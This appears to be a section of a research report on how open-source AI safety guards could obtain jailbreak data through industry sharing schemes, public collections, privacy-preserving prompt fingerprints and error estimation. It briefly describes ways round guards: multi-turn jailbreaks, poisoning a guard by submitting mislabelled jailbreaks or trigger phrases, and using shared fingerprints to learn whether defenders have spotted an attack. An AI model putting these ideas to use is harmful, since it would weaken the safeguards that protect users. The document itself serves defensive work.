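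Lantern had 31 member companies at the end of 2025, and 15 of them contributed signals that year. Applicants must meet legal, ethical and security requirements. A member that receives a signal must review it and may act only if it finds a violation of its own policies. This protects users from false reports but takes staff time. Members reported acting against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 because of these signals.

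The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), another industry body, runs a database of hashes of terrorist material, which covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024, according to GIFCT (2025). Members also follow a shared procedure for responding to attacks with a significant online element. They used it 14 times in 2025, twice as often as in 2024, and GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic among seven new members.

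Hashes are useful for pictures and videos because people often repost the same file. They are much less useful for jailbreaks, since an ordinary hash changes completely when someone changes one word of the prompt.

### Who shares jailbreaks?

The main exchange of jailbreaks is between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. They signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards, as well as attackers and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. By February 2026, they had shared whole collections of jailbreaks, according to its *Progress Update*. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to June testimony by the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026).

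Google, Meta and OpenAI also make open guards, but the agreement has probably done little for those guards so far. Google released its latest text guard before the agreement, and Meta released Llama Guard 4 only a month after it. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard seven months after the agreement, late enough to have benefited, but the Forum's update doesn't mention open guards. Alibaba, IBM and Mistral AI are not members of the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies, so a small guard project could wait a long time for access.

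By contrast, anyone can join the ROOST Model Community through GitHub or Discord. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, describes a hackathon in December 2025 where 75 people tested guards and written policies. Some teams tried jailbreaks that build up over several turns. Members publish their projects on GitHub, which helps operators adapt a guard but doesn't give developers a steady supply of new attacks.

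Open projects can also use public collections, such as the templates from JailbreakChat. Some come from games and contests, including Gandalf, in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. These collections provide plenty of training data, but they become outdated.

Prizes can bring in newer attacks. A guard project could run a contest like the Core Rule Set's and pay only for prompts that get past its current version.

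Researchers can also report jailbreaks privately, as they do software flaws. But a single jailbreak may work against several companies' models and guards, and a private report to one company doesn't help the others. An open project would need larger vendors to agree to pass on reports that affect its guard.

| Scheme | What participants share | Who can take part | What an open guard project gets |
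|---|---|---|---|
| OPNsense and Proofpoint | Alerts with masked addresses | OPNsense users | No jailbreaks |
| CrowdSec | Attackers' addresses | Anyone who runs its engine | No jailbreaks |
| Lantern | Web addresses, hashes, account details, keywords and prompts | Approved companies | Some harmful prompts, if its maker is a member |
| GIFCT | Hashes of terrorist material | Approved companies | No jailbreaks |
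| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks and other threats to AI models | Six AI companies | Possibly jailbreaks, if its maker is a member |
| ROOST Model Community | Policies, tests and projects | Anyone | Feedback and test results |

### Why prompts are harder to share than addresses

A prompt can contain names, medical details or company secrets. When attacks are rare, as in the earlier example, most flagged prompts may be false alarms, so an operator that shared every flagged prompt could be sharing mostly innocent customers' private text.

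Privacy rules can even stop one company's services from warning each other. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, give the example of a business assistant that detects an attack but can't send the prompt to the same company's consumer chatbot. The attack could then go unnoticed in the chatbot for months. Their remedy is to share a fingerprint of the prompt's meaning, which software produces in four steps:

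1. It replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders.
2. It converts the text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It replaces each positive number with 1 and every other number with 0.
4. It flips some of these bits at random, keeping each one with probability p = e^α / (e^α + 1).

If α is 2, the software flips about 12% of the bits. When two services receive the same prompt and flip bits independently, their fingerprints differ in 2p(1 − p) of the bits, where p is the share flipped, or about 21%. Fingerprints of unrelated prompts would differ in roughly half. A service can therefore search its own logs for prompts similar to one that another service flagged, without either service revealing the text.

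This matching scored an F1 of 94 in tests, compared with 77 for an older fingerprinting method. In a test at the scale of a large company, it was 79% accurate, which is 93% as accurate as it was without the privacy steps.

Fingerprints would help an open guard project much less. Its developers can't read a jailbreak's method from a fingerprint, so they can't write the variants they need for training. A project without traffic also has no logs to search for matches. An attacker who got onto the distribution list could compare the fingerprints with their own prompts to check whether defenders had noticed a particular jailbreak.

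Sharing a readable jailbreak has a different risk, because anyone who gets the jailbreak can use it until somebody blocks it. An open project could publish its guard's weights but share the training examples only with developers it trusts, though that would make it harder for anyone else to take over maintaining the guard.

False reports can also do more damage to a guard than to a blocklist. A maintainer can delete a wrong address from a blocklist, but developers may have to retrain a guard to undo the effect of a bad example. An attacker could submit jailbreaks labelled as harmless, or add an ordinary phrase to hundreds of real jailbreaks so that the guard learns to block everyone who uses it.

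CrowdSec's main protection wouldn't work for new jailbreaks, which are unlikely to have 50 independent reporters. But developers can test a suspected jailbreak using Piet and colleagues' active monitoring method. If the prompt unlocks several kinds of harm, they can accept it as real no matter who reported it. A prompt that doesn't could still be harmful, so a project should get its harmless examples from sources it trusts. It should also remove irrelevant phrases from reported jailbreaks before training on them.

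### Estimating a guard's errors without reading the prompts

Some operators can't let anyone read their users' prompts, even to check whether the guard judged them correctly. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, propose using a second model to estimate the probability that each decision is right:

c = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ)

Here x is the prompt, ŷ is the guard's verdict and y is the correct verdict. The second model learns from public prompts with known labels, so nobody has to label the private ones.

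The researchers tested this in October 2026 on three open guards and 13 public datasets. In each run, they held one dataset out of training and tested on it. The table shows how often the guard was right and how often the second model correctly predicted whether the guard was right. The third column gives the best result for each guard with GPT-5.4 as the second model. The last column gives the results for a much smaller model that received only BinaryShield fingerprints.

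| Guard | Guard's decisions that were right | Judged correctly by a model reading the prompts | Judged correctly from fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 69% | 83% | 72% |

A guard's verdict in these tests is either "safe" or "unsafe", so detecting a wrong verdict also reveals the right one. The third column therefore mainly shows that GPT-5.4 is a better guard than the three it checked. GPT-5.4 also has to read every prompt, which some operators don't allow. The fingerprints preserve more privacy, but with them the second model did little better than assuming that the guard was always right.

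The method is also unreliable for measuring a guard's overall accuracy. Among the models that gave probabilities, even the best-calibrated one was off by about 20 percentage points on unfamiliar data. These models were more useful for ranking a guard's decisions. With the best model for each guard, an operator could accept the highest-ranked 24% to 36% of decisions, at most 10% of which were wrong, and send the rest to a stronger guard.

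Finding a guard's mistakes in live traffic would be harder. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard misclassified 31% of the test prompts. The best second model caught 62% of those errors, but it also wrongly flagged roughly one in ten correct decisions. On a service where the guard is nearly always right, that would mean about 100,000 false alarms per million prompts. An operator could have another model check them, but there would be far too many for an open project's volunteers to review.

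### How much data would be enough?

Sangfor starts an update with about 30 examples of a new attack. Suppose a group of operators receives N prompts a day. A share f of these use the new attack, and operators notice and report each one with probability r. The average number of days they need to collect k examples is

D = k / (N · f · r)

If five prompts in a million use the new attack and operators report one in ten of them, there would be one reported example for every 2 million prompts. The table gives the average wait if each small service receives 10,000 prompts a day. All these figures are illustrative.

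| Who shares | Prompts a day | Wait for the first example | Wait for 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 small service | 10,000 | 200 days | 16 years |
| 20 small services | 200,000 | 10 days | 300 days |
| 100 small services | 1 million | 2 days | 60 days |
| 600 small services | 6 million | 8 hours | 10 days |
| 1 large vendor | 100 million | 30 minutes | 14 hours |

If the attack stays useful for ten days, 100 small services would collect 30 examples about 50 days too late. But they would probably have the first example within a few days. Peng and colleagues showed that developers can retrain a guard on variants of a single example, so an open project needs far less traffic than a vendor has. The project would have to check that example carefully, because one false report could also trigger an update.

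Acting on one example also helps against an adversary who uses an attack only 20 times. If every attempt reaches a participating service, operators have an 88% chance of reporting at least one. If only one attempt in ten reaches a participating service, the chance falls to 18%. An open project should therefore try to recruit the services that a funded adversary is most likely to attack, even if they have little traffic.

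Persuading operators to contribute may be the hardest part. Only about 1.2% of the pandemic coalition's members submitted domains through its main channel. At that rate, a project would need about 8,500 members to get reports from 100 services. A bargain like OPNsense's could persuade more operators to contribute, but an open guard project has less to offer in return, because any contributor who got early updates under the Apache 2.0 licence could share the new weights with everyone else.

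Paid testers could supply some of the missing data. A tester who finds a new jailbreak provides the first example without any user traffic, and can then write the other 29 examples.
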